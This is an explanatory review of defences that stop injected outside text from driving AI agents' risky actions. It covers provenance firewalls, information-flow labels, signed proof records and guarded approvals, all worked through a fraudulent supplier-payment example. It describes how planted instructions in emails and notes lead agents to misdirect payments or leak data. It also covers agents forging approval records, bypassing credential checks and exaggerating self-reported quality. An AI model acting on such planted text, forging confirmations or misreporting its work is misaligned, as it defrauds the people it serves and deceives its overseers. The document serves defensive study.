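The gate is ordinary code and doesn't rely on a model's judgment. To find the notes behind an action, it first uses any record numbers the agent cited. If the agent cited none, the gate takes the target from the proposed call, such as an account or a web address, and looks for records with the same target. If several match, it uses the lowest trust level among them, unless the platform has a confirmation for that target. If the match is partial or missing, the gate treats every retrieved note as support for the action and uses the lowest trust level among those.

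### The supplier's bank details in the firewall

In the supplier example, the platform would record the email and the later summary like this:

| Field | The email | The summary |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The new bank details | "Details updated and approved" |
| Source | Outside email | Outside email, through the ticket |
| Trust level | External | External |
| Transformation history | None | A clerk copied it, then a model summarised it |
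| Risk labels | Payment | Payment |
| Derived from outside material | Yes | Yes |

The payment agent finds the summary and proposes a transfer to the new account. The gate traces the account number to an external source. A payment needs user-confirmed support, so the gate blocks the transfer regardless of the word "approved". The platform can then ask an employee to confirm the account.

The table depends on the platform knowing that the clerk copied the number from an email, but many ticket systems record only that the clerk typed it. The trust level would then be user history, and the summary would look better supported than it is. The gate would still block the payment, but it would let the agent open a saved workflow suggested in the email.

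"User-confirmed" also means only that a user agreed to something, not that the user checked it. An employee who clicks "yes" to confirm the new account without ringing the supplier gives it the same trust level as one who made the call. The six levels rank who can authorise an action, which is why "trusted tool" ranks below "user history". A reply from the bank confirming the account holder's name therefore ranks below an old note from the user, even though it is better evidence. Because the levels don't record verification, a company would need a separate field for the check, with the person, method, date and outcome.

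*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides memory by function instead of trust. The system separates original evidence, search cues and factual claims, and only a supported claim can serve as a fact in an answer. It outperformed other memory systems on two benchmarks of long conversations, especially on questions that required tracking sources. In such a system, the supplier summary could help the agent find the ticket without counting as evidence of approval.

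### Which parts of the firewall matter?

Xu and colleagues tested the firewall on attacks that used outside text to trigger a risky action in a later task, and on legitimate risky actions that a user had confirmed. They also removed parts of the system to see which were necessary. The table shows results for 30 attacks and 12 legitimate actions, with notes written by two small models. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

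| Version | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5-3B notes | Attacks that succeeded, Llama-3-8B notes | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notes, no defence | 87% | 100% | – |
| Ordinary notes, filter for suspicious content | 27% | 30% | 50% |
| Ordinary notes, gate | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Notes that mention their source, no gate | 97% | 100% | – |
| Notes that mention their source, simple source filter | 0% | 0% | 0% |
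| Full firewall | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gate alone stopped every attack, but it also blocked every legitimate action, because ordinary notes had no reliable record of a confirmation. Mentioning the source in the text didn't help without a program to act on it. The simple source filter did as well as the full firewall, so this test doesn't show that software has to match trust levels to types of action.

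Inferring a note's source afterwards from its wording did not work either. On 726 cases made from recorded agent runs, a strict version of this method blocked every legitimate action, and a permissive version let through 98.4% of attacks.

The full firewall stopped all 629 attacks in those cases. Every legitimate action had a confirmation on record and no attack did, so any gate that requires confirmation would separate them if its code worked. The result shows only that the code does what its designers intended, not how often a real company's records would be complete and correct.

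The tests also show why a low attack rate doesn't make ordinary notes safe. In one set of tests, notes by Qwen2.5-3B led to an unauthorised action in 8.3% of attacks, but 99% of the notes presented outside material as the user's own history or as something similarly authoritative. A more capable agent might act on more of those notes.

### When the platform's own records are wrong

The firewall depends on the platform assigning every label correctly. Xu and colleagues tested this assumption by removing or corrupting some of the records.

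| Fault in the records | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of source records missing | 0% | 89% |
| 20% of source records missing | 0% | 81% |
| 20% of confirmations missing | 0% | 78% |
| 10% of outside sources labelled as user history | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of risky actions labelled as read-only | 11.2% | 100% |

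Missing records blocked legitimate work but let no attacks through, because the gate treats a missing label as the worst case. False records were more dangerous. When about one in ten confirmations was false, about one in eleven attacks succeeded, so nothing behind the gate caught the false confirmations. Mislabelled sources did no damage here only because risky actions needed a confirmation anyway. A company that let "user history" authorise small payments would lose that protection.

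A confirmation can be forged without a criminal being involved, because an agent that can set the ticket's status could record an approval that no person gave. Xu and colleagues recommend storing confirmations in a log that nobody can edit afterwards and linking each one to a signed-in user. Neither measure would help if the employee had been tricked into confirming.

Search can also cause legitimate actions to fail. When the researchers added 20 irrelevant notes and the search returned ten, the firewall allowed 79% of legitimate actions. When the search returned 20, the figure rose to 99%. The confirmations for the blocked actions were still in storage, but the search hadn't found them. A payment system could avoid this by looking up the confirmation by account number instead of searching for similar text.

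### Labels that follow data through a computation

The firewall checks notes from earlier tasks. Information-flow control, an older idea from computer security, labels each piece of data and carries the labels through every step of a task. CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, applies this to agents. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
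2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values such as a name or an account number.
3. The software that runs the program stores each value with tags for where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

A planted instruction in an email can't change the plan, because the planning model never reads the email. The instruction can still change a value the plan uses. In the supplier case, the plan "find the account number, then pay" would be correct but the number would be wrong, and only the tags could stop the payment.

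CaMeL checks the tags when a tool is about to run. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it starts. They rank data as trusted, from the user, from an untrusted source, or extracted by the second model, and any derived value gets the worst label among its inputs. One of their example rules covers payments:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path through the plan". Under the rule, a plan may never send money if the recipient or the amount derives from untrusted data. If a plan breaks a rule, the software describes the violation and prompts the planning model to repair it. In one example, a security team must approve cutting any computer off from the network, and the repair adds a step that requests this approval. Checking the plan in advance can confirm that it includes this step, but not that the team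 will approve when the plan runs.

The check can also reject safe plans because it can't determine how many times a loop will run, so it allows for possibilities that might never occur. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out a different weakness. CaMeL's plans inherit features from Python that make the flow of information hard to analyse in advance, and the paper suggests a purpose-built language instead.

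### The price of treating outside text as untrusted

FIDES, a Microsoft system, also hides untrusted data from the planning model, but lets the model look at it when necessary. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each item a label, T for trusted or U for untrusted. The platform keeps the labels in a metadata field, with a separate label for each part of a tool's reply if needed. When a model combines two items, x and y, the result z gets the more restrictive label:

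ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), where T ⊔ U = U

Once the planning model has read one untrusted email, the conversation and everything the model decides afterwards count as untrusted, and the platform blocks any action with serious consequences. FIDES avoids some of this by storing the email under a variable name, so the model can forward the contents without reading them.

Costa and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent. With the policies switched on, none succeeded against either the basic agent or FIDES. The table shows the share of tasks GPT-4o completed without an attack.

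| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic, with policies | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, no policies | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

GPT-4o is an old model and often confused the variable names. With OpenAI's later o1 model, FIDES's score on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. But better models won't remove all of the loss. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the policies block the payment because the file is untrusted, whether the bill is honest or fraudulent. Paying suppliers always involves documents from outside the company, so a rule that outside text may never influence a payment would stop the accounts department from working.

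A narrower rule that checks each argument is more practical. Costa and colleagues explain that a policy can require a trusted recipient for a message but allow untrusted content in the body. For payments, the account number would have to come from a confirmed record, while the amount and reference could come from the invoice. The policies they tested did not check arguments, so an agent could make a trusted decision to send a message and still fill it with untrusted text.

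A similar problem arises when a model's summary combines information from several sources, such as the supplier's postal address from the company's own records and the new account number from the email. By default, FIDES would label the whole summary untrusted, including the correct address. Xu and colleagues' rule applies to each claim separately, so the address could keep its higher level. But the platform must identify which source supports each claim. It can match an account number exactly, but not a phrase such as "use the new details".

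### Why a yes-or-no answer can be dangerous

FIDES can let some untrusted information through by having the second model read an email and return only "true" or "false", or one choice from a fixed list. Such an answer has too little room for a hidden command, so a policy may accept it as a basis for action. For example, the planning model can learn whether an email contains a meeting request without reading the email.

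This works against planted commands, but a status is often a yes-or-no answer too. If the question is "has the company approved these bank details?", a false "true" is enough for the payment agent to make the payment. The second model could return "true" simply because the word "approved" appears in the summary. A policy that accepts short answers should therefore exclude questions about approval and verification, which the platform can answer from its own records. Costa and colleagues did not use this feature in their tests, so there is no measurement of how often it would fail.

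Labels must also be kept when data is stored. In Costa and colleagues' formal model, data that a tool writes to storage inherits the labels of whatever influenced it. That would cover the supplier summary if the same system wrote and retrieved it. But if a separate program wrote the summary, and the payment system treats the company's document store as trusted, the label is lost. Costa and colleagues themselves use a search of a corporate database as an example of trusted information. Xu and colleagues argue that neither CaMeL nor FIDES was designed to preserve a source's authority through a summary and into a later task, although they tested neither.

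### Who did the check?

A label such as "trusted" is too coarse to show what happened. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a field with five possible values. The examples from the supplier case are invented.

| Value | What might justify it |
|---|---|
| Unverified | Nobody has checked the account |
| Self-verified | The model that wrote the summary reviewed it |
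| Peer-verified | Another agent reviewed the summary |
| Tool-verified | A bank lookup matched the account to the supplier's name |
| Human-verified | The clerk rang the supplier on the number already on file |

The second and third values should count for little here, because rereading the summary adds no evidence about the account. For a change of bank details, a company could reasonably accept only the last two values, or perhaps only the last.

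The vocabulary is also useless if agents can choose their own value. Prakash simulated ten agents, three of which exaggerated the quality of their work. Choosing the agent with the highest self-reported score gave an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random and 0.95 for choosing by an independently established score. The 0.95 is a best case, because the simulation used each agent's true quality as the independent score. Self-reported scores did worse than chance in ten of the 36 variations, mostly when many agents exaggerated a lot. A test with three versions of Claude pointed the same way, though it had only ten tasks.

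Prakash's values record what kind of checker reviewed a claim but not what the checker found. Suppose the clerk rings the supplier, who denies having changed banks. A human has now checked the claim and found it false. Labelling it "human-verified" could lead someone to pay the wrong account, but labelling it "unverified" would invite someone to try the payment again.

### "Not checked" and "failed"

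In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) describes Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol in which agents attach signed records to their claims. A separate service holds the signing keys and keeps a log that the agent can't write to. The protocol gives each claim one of three results. A claim is *proven* only if records made by someone other than the agent establish it, *unproven* if the evidence is missing or insufficient, and *failed* if it is malformed or a record contradicts it.

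Applied to the claim that a manager approved the supplier's new account, the three results would work like this:

| What the receiving agent has | Result | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| No record of a decision | Unproven | Ask the manager |
| Only the sending agent's statement that the manager approved | Unproven | Ask the manager |
| A signed record of the manager's approval | Proven | Continue with the other checks |
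| A signed record that the manager refused | Failed | Stop and find out why the agent claimed approval |

A field with only "true" and "false" would put the first two rows and the last in the same category. The difference matters because an automated system might keep asking about an unproven claim until someone approves it, but it should not keep asking after a refusal.

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of which were false in some way. PCM rejected 626 of the false messages, accepted 76 with a flag that a claim was unproven, and accepted only ten without a warning. In each of those ten, the evidence was out of date. The sender cited a set of software tests that had passed, but the code had since changed and the tests had failed. Models of six existing protocols accepted between 504 and all 712 of the false messages. Most of those protocols establish who sent a message or who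 authorised a purchase, not whether the sender's account of events is true, so the comparison shows a gap in what they cover more than a fault in how they work.

The 76 flagged messages are safe only if the receiving software acts on the flag. If the software passes a message to a model with the word "unproven" attached, the problem Hu measured returns. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test, and assumes the signing service is honest.

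In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) require software to record an unavailable measurement as null, the standard marker for "no value", together with a reason, rather than substitute zero or a default score. A fraud score of zero would suggest that someone had assessed the payment and found no risk, when the scoring service might have been offline. Ozturk and Aydiner present this as a requirement of their specification and do not claim that their own system has been shown to meet it.

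Brandes's software, described in *Evidence Records for Public-Record Changes* (2026), tracks changes to clinical trial records in a public registry. For some changes, it had not stored the later version of the record. One of its rules treated a field from that missing version as if the trial's researchers had deleted it, when the software should have recorded the field's status as unknown. Brandes had to issue a correction.

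Brandes also separates facts that a reader can check from judgements about their importance. Records show whether a trial changed its main outcome after a certain date, but reviewers disagreed about whether such changes were "critical". Given the same 30 cases, four reviewers confirmed that rating for 4, 5, 12 and 17 of them. Brandes therefore kept the importance rating but marked it "uncalibrated". A payment system could similarly record "A clerk rang the supplier on 3 March, and the supplier confirmed the account" in a verification field and store a model's "low risk" rating elsewhere.

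### Showing the status to a reader

The same default can apply to what people see on the screen. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), a model has to attach a reference to a stored claim whenever it gives a figure. A separate program compares the figure with the claim and adds a verification mark if they match. In the paper's example, the stored claim is that the Philippine economy grew by 5.7% in 2024. If the model writes 5.7 with the reference, the figure gets the mark, and so can 6 if the policy allows rounding to a whole number. Without the reference, 5.7 gets no mark, even though it is correct.

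A figure without a mark therefore counts as unverified, whereas Hu's checkers gave an unlabelled claim the benefit of the doubt. The mark shows only that the answer matches the stored claim, so an error in the database would produce an incorrect figure with a mark. Marks also help only readers who notice when one is missing.

### Who may raise a status?

A system that can only lower trust would eventually block everything that came from outside the company, but some of it, such as a new supplier's account number, has to become usable at some point. The systems differ in who can raise the level of trust.

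Xu and colleagues rely on a user's confirmation. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, the platform assigns each note a permission based on the channel it came through. Untrusted text can't support an action, an agent's own notes can inform an answer, and text from users and trusted tools can support actions. However, the value in an untrusted note becomes usable if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it, or if the user gives a single-use authorisation for that exact action.

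The first route suits the supplier case, because a business register and a bank may both have more information about the supplier than the employee does. It also limits the damage if one trusted source is wrong. But the platform has to decide which sources count as independent, since the same clerk may have copied the same email into two separate internal databases.

In tests on eight frontier models, existing types of defence let through up to 68% of attacks that disguised a note's origin, while the paper's method let through none. In the same paper, a program checked all 3,270 possible states of a small formal model and found no violations. Both results assume the platform labels each channel correctly.

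*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the user endorse data rather than approve each action. Suppose an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring an action with real consequences. Instead of approving ten actions, the user can approve the email once. The platform then relabels the email as trusted, and the agent completes the list.

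Endorsing a whole email saves time, but the endorsement covers everything in it. An employee who endorsed the supplier's email so that the agent could update a contact name would also have made the new account number trusted. For bank details, the endorsement should cover only one value, and a later payment still needs its own check that the endorsement applies to it.

### How many approvals can people handle?

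Every blocked action becomes either a failed task or a question for a person. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they approve them without reading. Too many requests can therefore produce careless confirmations, and Xu and colleagues' firewall relies on confirmation records.

Labels can reduce approval requests, because the platform needs to ask only when an action breaks a policy. Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini model. The basic agent asked for approval before every action with serious consequences.

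| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|
| Basic | 24% |
| Basic, with labels | 36% |
| FIDES | 50% |
| Prudentia, which knows the policies and plans around them | 59% |

On the tasks it completed, the basic agent needed about 48 approvals in total. Adding labels reduced this to 32, and FIDES needed 19. The researchers assumed that a person would approve every legitimate request, so the experiment doesn't measure how carefully people respond to them.

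The wording of approval requests may matter as much as how many there are. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing where the data came from and how the platform has labelled it, since an attacker can't change either, but they leave the design to future work. An employee who sees only "Approve payment to Northgate Supplies?" has little reason to hesitate. If the request instead reads "This account number came from an outside email on 2 March. There is no record of a call to the supplier", the employee can see that they still need to call the supplier.

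## What should be checked before a recorded approval lets an action go ahead?

Software should check that someone entitled to decide approved this particular action, under the rules that apply to it, and that the approval still stands. A log line reading "Alice approved" isn't enough, because it doesn't identify the version Alice saw, the policy in force or the steps that led to the action (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, *Guarded Commits*, 2026).

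Checking a recorded approval mattered less before agents, because the person who approved a code change on GitHub usually also held the login that merged it. With an agent, a person may approve the change in one program while the agent holds the login in another. The agent can then act without the approval, or use the approval for something else.

### A click in the chat window

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. To make the claim testable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments sent in March and requires a signed-in person to approve a grant before each email is sent. A grant is a permission issued by the firm's authorization server, and here it must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes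 if the file changes.

| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Did it meet the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a grant | A user approved that grant for this recipient and attachment | Yes |
| tx-23 | A confirmation in the agent's chat window | Complete, but contains no matching grant | No |
| tx-31 | No grant | Lost in a storage migration | Undecidable |

The second email is enough to refute the firm's claim. The user may have wanted to send it, but the only record of that comes from the agent's own interface.

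Signatures can show that nobody has altered the entries in a log, but not that the log is complete. Zhao checks for missing entries by comparing the log with a record the agent doesn't write, such as the mail gateway's list of deliveries. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Act doesn't specify which records would settle a claim like the firm's.

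### How a guarded commit works

Bindschaedler and colleagues put the check immediately before an action that nobody can easily undo. They call carrying out such an action a commit. Their design has four main steps:

1. A transaction manager, which the agent doesn't control, fixes the policy version and the current state of a ledger. The ledger is append-only, so programs can add decisions but not change old ones.
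2. A validator checks that every route through the planned workflow includes the required review.
3. A reviewer sees a stored snapshot of the evidence and approves, edits or rejects the proposal. The ledger receives the decision, the reviewer's identity, the policy version and a hash of the approved item, which the paper calls the artifact.
4. An adapter compares the ledger record with the pending action. This small program is the only one that holds the credential for the action, such as a banking password.

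The adapter acts only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What the adapter checks | Supplier example |
|---|---|---|
| Required review on the path taken | The steps that ran included the right kind of review for that path | An "urgent payment" route can't skip the finance manager |
| Same policy and ledger state | The decision used the versions fixed at the start | An approval under last year's payment rules doesn't count |
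| Same artifact | The item's hash matches the approved one | The account number is still the one the manager approved |
| Safe reuse | An earlier decision or automatic rule passes extra tests | Approval of the old account doesn't cover the new one |

The record of which path the workflow took comes from the software running the workflow or from signed records of each step, never from the language model. If a reviewer edits the proposal, the ledger stores the hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter may use only the result.

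The system can reuse an earlier decision only if the policy version is the same, the case matches, and there is proof that the first reviewer's authority is still sufficient. It also writes a new ledger record for the new action, so one old approval can't cover a series of later actions unnoticed.

These checks work only if the agent can't reach the credential. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands with access to the user's credentials, so an agent could bypass the adapter. They suggest short-lived tokens, network restrictions or sandboxing, but leave it to each company to keep the agent away from the credentials.

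### The account number changes after approval

Suppose the clerk in the supplier example rings the supplier, who confirms a new account ending in 4471. The finance manager approves a payment of €8,200 to it. The payment instruction contains the supplier's name, account number, amount and invoice number, and the ledger stores a hash of that instruction.

Before the transfer, the agent retrieves another summary and changes the account number to one ending in 9036. The adapter hashes the new instruction and stops the payment because the hash doesn't match that of the approved instruction. In the original version of the example, nobody had approved anything, so the adapter would have stopped the payment because there was no approval in the ledger.

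The hash must cover the account number for this to work. If the manager approved only a PDF of the invoice, and the agent looked up the account later, the PDF's hash would still match even if that account was wrong. Zhao finds a similar gap in a draft standard for agent authorization, whose minimum log entry includes the requested action but not details such as the recipient.

European payment rules already require a check that a payment matches what a person approved. As Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill explain in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), the code that authorises a remote payment must be tied to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either one invalidates the code.

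The same problem arises in publishing when an editor changes the meaning of an approved claim and the approval still refers to the earlier wording. Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, propose a permit that covers one exact version and works once. They also point out that exact matching doesn't correct errors in the approval itself, so the adapter would still pay a fraudster's account if the manager had approved it.

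### What the tests of guarded commits measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues first tested the validator on 999 artificial workflow plans. They made some of the plans faulty by removing a required review, substituting the wrong kind of review or leaving some branches uncovered. The validator accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. This shows that the algorithm handles the faults its designers chose, but gives little evidence about whether an agent could get around it in practice.

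They then replayed 271,035 recorded cases from three public datasets: code changes written by agents, machine translations for Wikipedia, and suggestions from a writing assistant. The stored item was available in 252,386 cases, and its hash matched every time. The records were therefore good enough to reconstruct what had been approved, but the replay didn't test whether the adapter would block a wrong action.

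The replay also tested how much work could be saved by reusing earlier decisions. When a case matched an earlier one, the software applied the earlier decision, and the researchers compared it with the person's actual decision. The last column is calculated from the paper's totals.

| Dataset | Cases | Reviews skipped through reuse | Skipped reviews where the person had decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|
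| Code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% | about 4% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | about 32% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | about 38% |

Part of the difference probably comes from how a matching case was defined. For code, the proposed change had to match. For translations, the source text and languages had to match, and for writing suggestions, the preceding text had to match, but the machine's output did not have to match in either case. The software could therefore apply a decision about one draft to a different one. A payment system would make the same mistake if it matched approvals by supplier name but not by account number.

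Adding an automatic rule made the translation results worse. The rule let short, low-risk passages skip review if they passed some simple checks, but people had decided differently in about 63% of the extra cases. The researchers could trace the problem to this rule because the ledger recorded which rule had settled each case.

Disagreement with a reviewer doesn't prove that the reused decision was wrong, since two people may edit the same translation differently. None of the datasets contained proof of the reviewers' authority, so the researchers tested that check on invented data. Most importantly, they didn't compare their design with an approval system in use. None of the existing tools they surveyed met all four conditions as supplied, but how many wrong actions the full set would prevent is unknown.

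### What a decision record must preserve

The adapter needs to know only whether an approval covers the payment, but someone who questions the decision a year later needs to know how the company reached it. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examines records of how a disputed or uncertain claim receives an official status. Without such a record, people tend to read too much into the status, such as taking "accepted" to mean "true".

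Brandes considers a record sufficient if it is true and lets a reader explain the status, see its limits, work through the decision again and challenge it. That requires answers to ten questions. The answers here are invented examples for the supplier's new account.

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What was the claim, and who made it? | An email in the supplier's name gave a new account number |
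| Why was it unsettled? | Someone else could have sent the email |
| What material did the decision rest on? | The email, an old invoice and the clerk's notes of the call |
| Who decided? | The finance manager |
| Which rule applied, and how? | New details require a call to a number already on file, and the clerk made one |
| What status resulted, and what does it cover? | Approved for payments to this supplier for 12 months |
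| What does the status not establish? | That any particular invoice is correct |
| What must stay true? | The supplier still uses the account |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | They can reread the documents but not repeat the original call |
| How can someone challenge it? | The supplier can write to the head of finance |

Brandes distinguishes whether a record has the right form, whether its answers are specific enough, whether they are true, and whether the decision was right. General-purpose software checks can establish only the first. Under an earlier format by Brandes, a record passed even though all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. Stricter checks rejected that record but passed a false one in which a dissenting vote was recorded as agreement. To detect this, someone would have to compare the record with a log that the decision-maker didn't write.

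A truthful record can help even when the decision is wrong. In another of Brandes's invented cases, a system misapplied a rule about changes to clinical trials. The record included the rule and the relevant dates, so a reader could reapply the rule and find the error.

Real records often fall short of this. Brandes examined 25 statements from an EU database in which online platforms explain why they restricted content or accounts. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. None said how to challenge the decision. The law requires that information in the notice sent to the user, but the public database has no field for it. One platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the field for the facts. Another said it had copied the decision date into the field for the content's date so that the upload would work. The sample is small, and a language model graded the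 statements before Brandes checked the grades. But a compulsory field evidently doesn't guarantee a useful answer.

### Status when the payment went out

Suppose the agent pays the supplier on 5 March while the ticket is still pending, and the manager approves the account on 9 March. An auditor who opens the ticket in April sees "approved" and may wrongly conclude that the payment was authorised. Conversely, if the manager approved the account on 3 March and withdrew the approval on 9 March, the 5 March payment would look unauthorised in April even though it was authorised when made.

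Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, require a verifier to establish the approval status that applied to the event under review. The verifier also records the status at the time of inspection, but can't use it instead. Each status entry must include its issuer and the time it took effect. Withdrawing an approval adds an entry and leaves the original in place.

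Even a complete history may not settle whether the payment was valid. Suppose someone took over the manager's account on 1 March and the company found out on 9 March. A check on 5 March would have found a valid approval, even though an intruder had given it. Li and Xia leave the consequences to the company's policy, which must cover cases like this as well as delays in publishing a withdrawal. The policy must also specify whether to reject a payment, hold it or refer it to a person when the status service is offline.

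The guarded commit needs a similar rule for withdrawals. It fixes the policy and ledger state at the start of a transaction, so a company must decide what happens if the manager withdraws approval just before the transfer.

Li and Xia present a design that they haven't built or tested. They warn that a compromised program can sign a false record.

### Models gather evidence and code gives the verdict

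Ordinary code can compare hashes and dates but can't easily interpret an email or a contract, so some designs use a model to read the text and code to make the decision. In *Split the Labor* (2026), a model reads each source separately and fills in a fixed set of fields, which an explicit rule then combines. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives one reason for separating these tasks. A model acting as judge may detect that the evidence conflicts but still pick a side because the prompt requires an answer. A separate controller can block that answer and pass the case to a person.

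Balakavi (2026), in *Persuaded, Not Informed*, tested such a division of labour on 100 sales calls. The task was to decide whether a potential customer qualified for a deal. In 31 cases, the sales representative said that the order fitted the customer's budget or timetable, but the company's price list or installation policy showed otherwise. A model that read only the transcript accepted 29 of the 31 false assurances. When the model instead extracted the products, quantities, budget and deadline, and code checked them against the company's records, 28 of the 31 were caught.

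That comparison exaggerates the benefit of code, because the model reading the transcript had no price list. In a fairer test, each model was given the catalogue, extracted the facts and gave its own verdict on budget and timing. Balakavi then replaced only that verdict with one that code computed from the same facts.

| Model | Calls fully correct, verdict by model | Calls fully correct, verdict by code |
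|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75% | 80% |

For the last two models, the difference is small enough to be due to chance. With strong models, the better argument for code is that a persuasive sentence can't change how the code applies a rule, though it can still mislead the model that extracts the facts. Code can also apply the wrong rule consistently. An early version of Balakavi's program read the installation policy's thresholds in the wrong direction, which lowered accuracy by about 50 percentage points.

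The approach needs a rule precise enough to program, such as "the ledger must contain an approval for this account number" rather than "the email must look genuine".

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to tasks where nobody has specified the checks in advance. Models break an agent's result into claims, propose checks, run them and review the evidence. An ordinary program then computes the verdict by fixed rules. A check that crashes, times out or returns unusable output never counts as a pass. At least one check must examine the finished work, so a result cannot pass on the agent's activity record alone.

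The researchers used the system to choose the best of five attempts at each of 89 computing tasks. It got credit for 80 tasks, while a method in which the same model scored the attempts got credit for 74. The choice mattered in only 36 tasks, of which the system got credit for 30 and the scoring method for 24. The comparison may have favoured the system, because a task counted as a success if any attempt tied for first was correct, and a system with five possible verdicts is likely to produce more ties than one with fine-grained scores.

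Models still decide what the task requires and which checks to run. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a missed requirement or an unsuitable check can lead to a wrong verdict. For example, if no model includes a check that someone phoned the supplier, the program can correctly combine the passed checks and still approve the wrong account.

### When a person approves a generated summary

If the agent writes the text on the approval screen, the manager approves a description that may not match the transfer. Kodathala and colleagues recommend generating the screen from the actual instruction and clearly labelling any explanation from the agent as untrusted.

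Even an accurate description of the next step may leave out what matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks harmless, but the file contains data the user said not to send.

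The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's rules. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
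| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The last screen added one sentence connecting the earlier steps to the request, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice data. This screen's advantage over the full log could be due to chance, and people using it still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

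A tracking program, not the agent, is meant to supply that sentence from recorded events. The sentence was always correct in the experiment, but in a separate test the program flagged only 107 of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause the overreliance it is meant to prevent, and they haven't yet tested whether people would notice the error. People rarely open the sources behind AI answers, so there is little reason to expect a manager to open the ticket behind a summary that reads "details updated and approved".

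### How much can people review?

Frequent requests make careful review harder. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent approved 97% of requests to run individual commands. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced the text of one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated model-based check blocked 89% of the same commands, though Anthropic was promoting that check. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful, but the stakes were equally low throughout a session,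 so they don't readily explain the decline in refusals.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trend among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in real projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and they wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The researchers had no measure of the code's quality, so they can't tell whether the reviewers became less careful or the agents' code improved.

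Some people stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, actions were approved automatically, often because users wanted to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the files.

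Automated checks can take over some of this work, but Anthropic's check looks for commands that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. A transfer to a fraudster's account looks much like one to the supplier's, and telling them apart requires outside evidence. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A company that changes suppliers' bank details a few times a month has time to make a phone call for each change, and can let the adapter compare the account numbers. The approval form could ask which number the clerk dialled and who answered. Answering these questions takes more thought than clicking "approve", though a clerk in a hurry could make up the answers.
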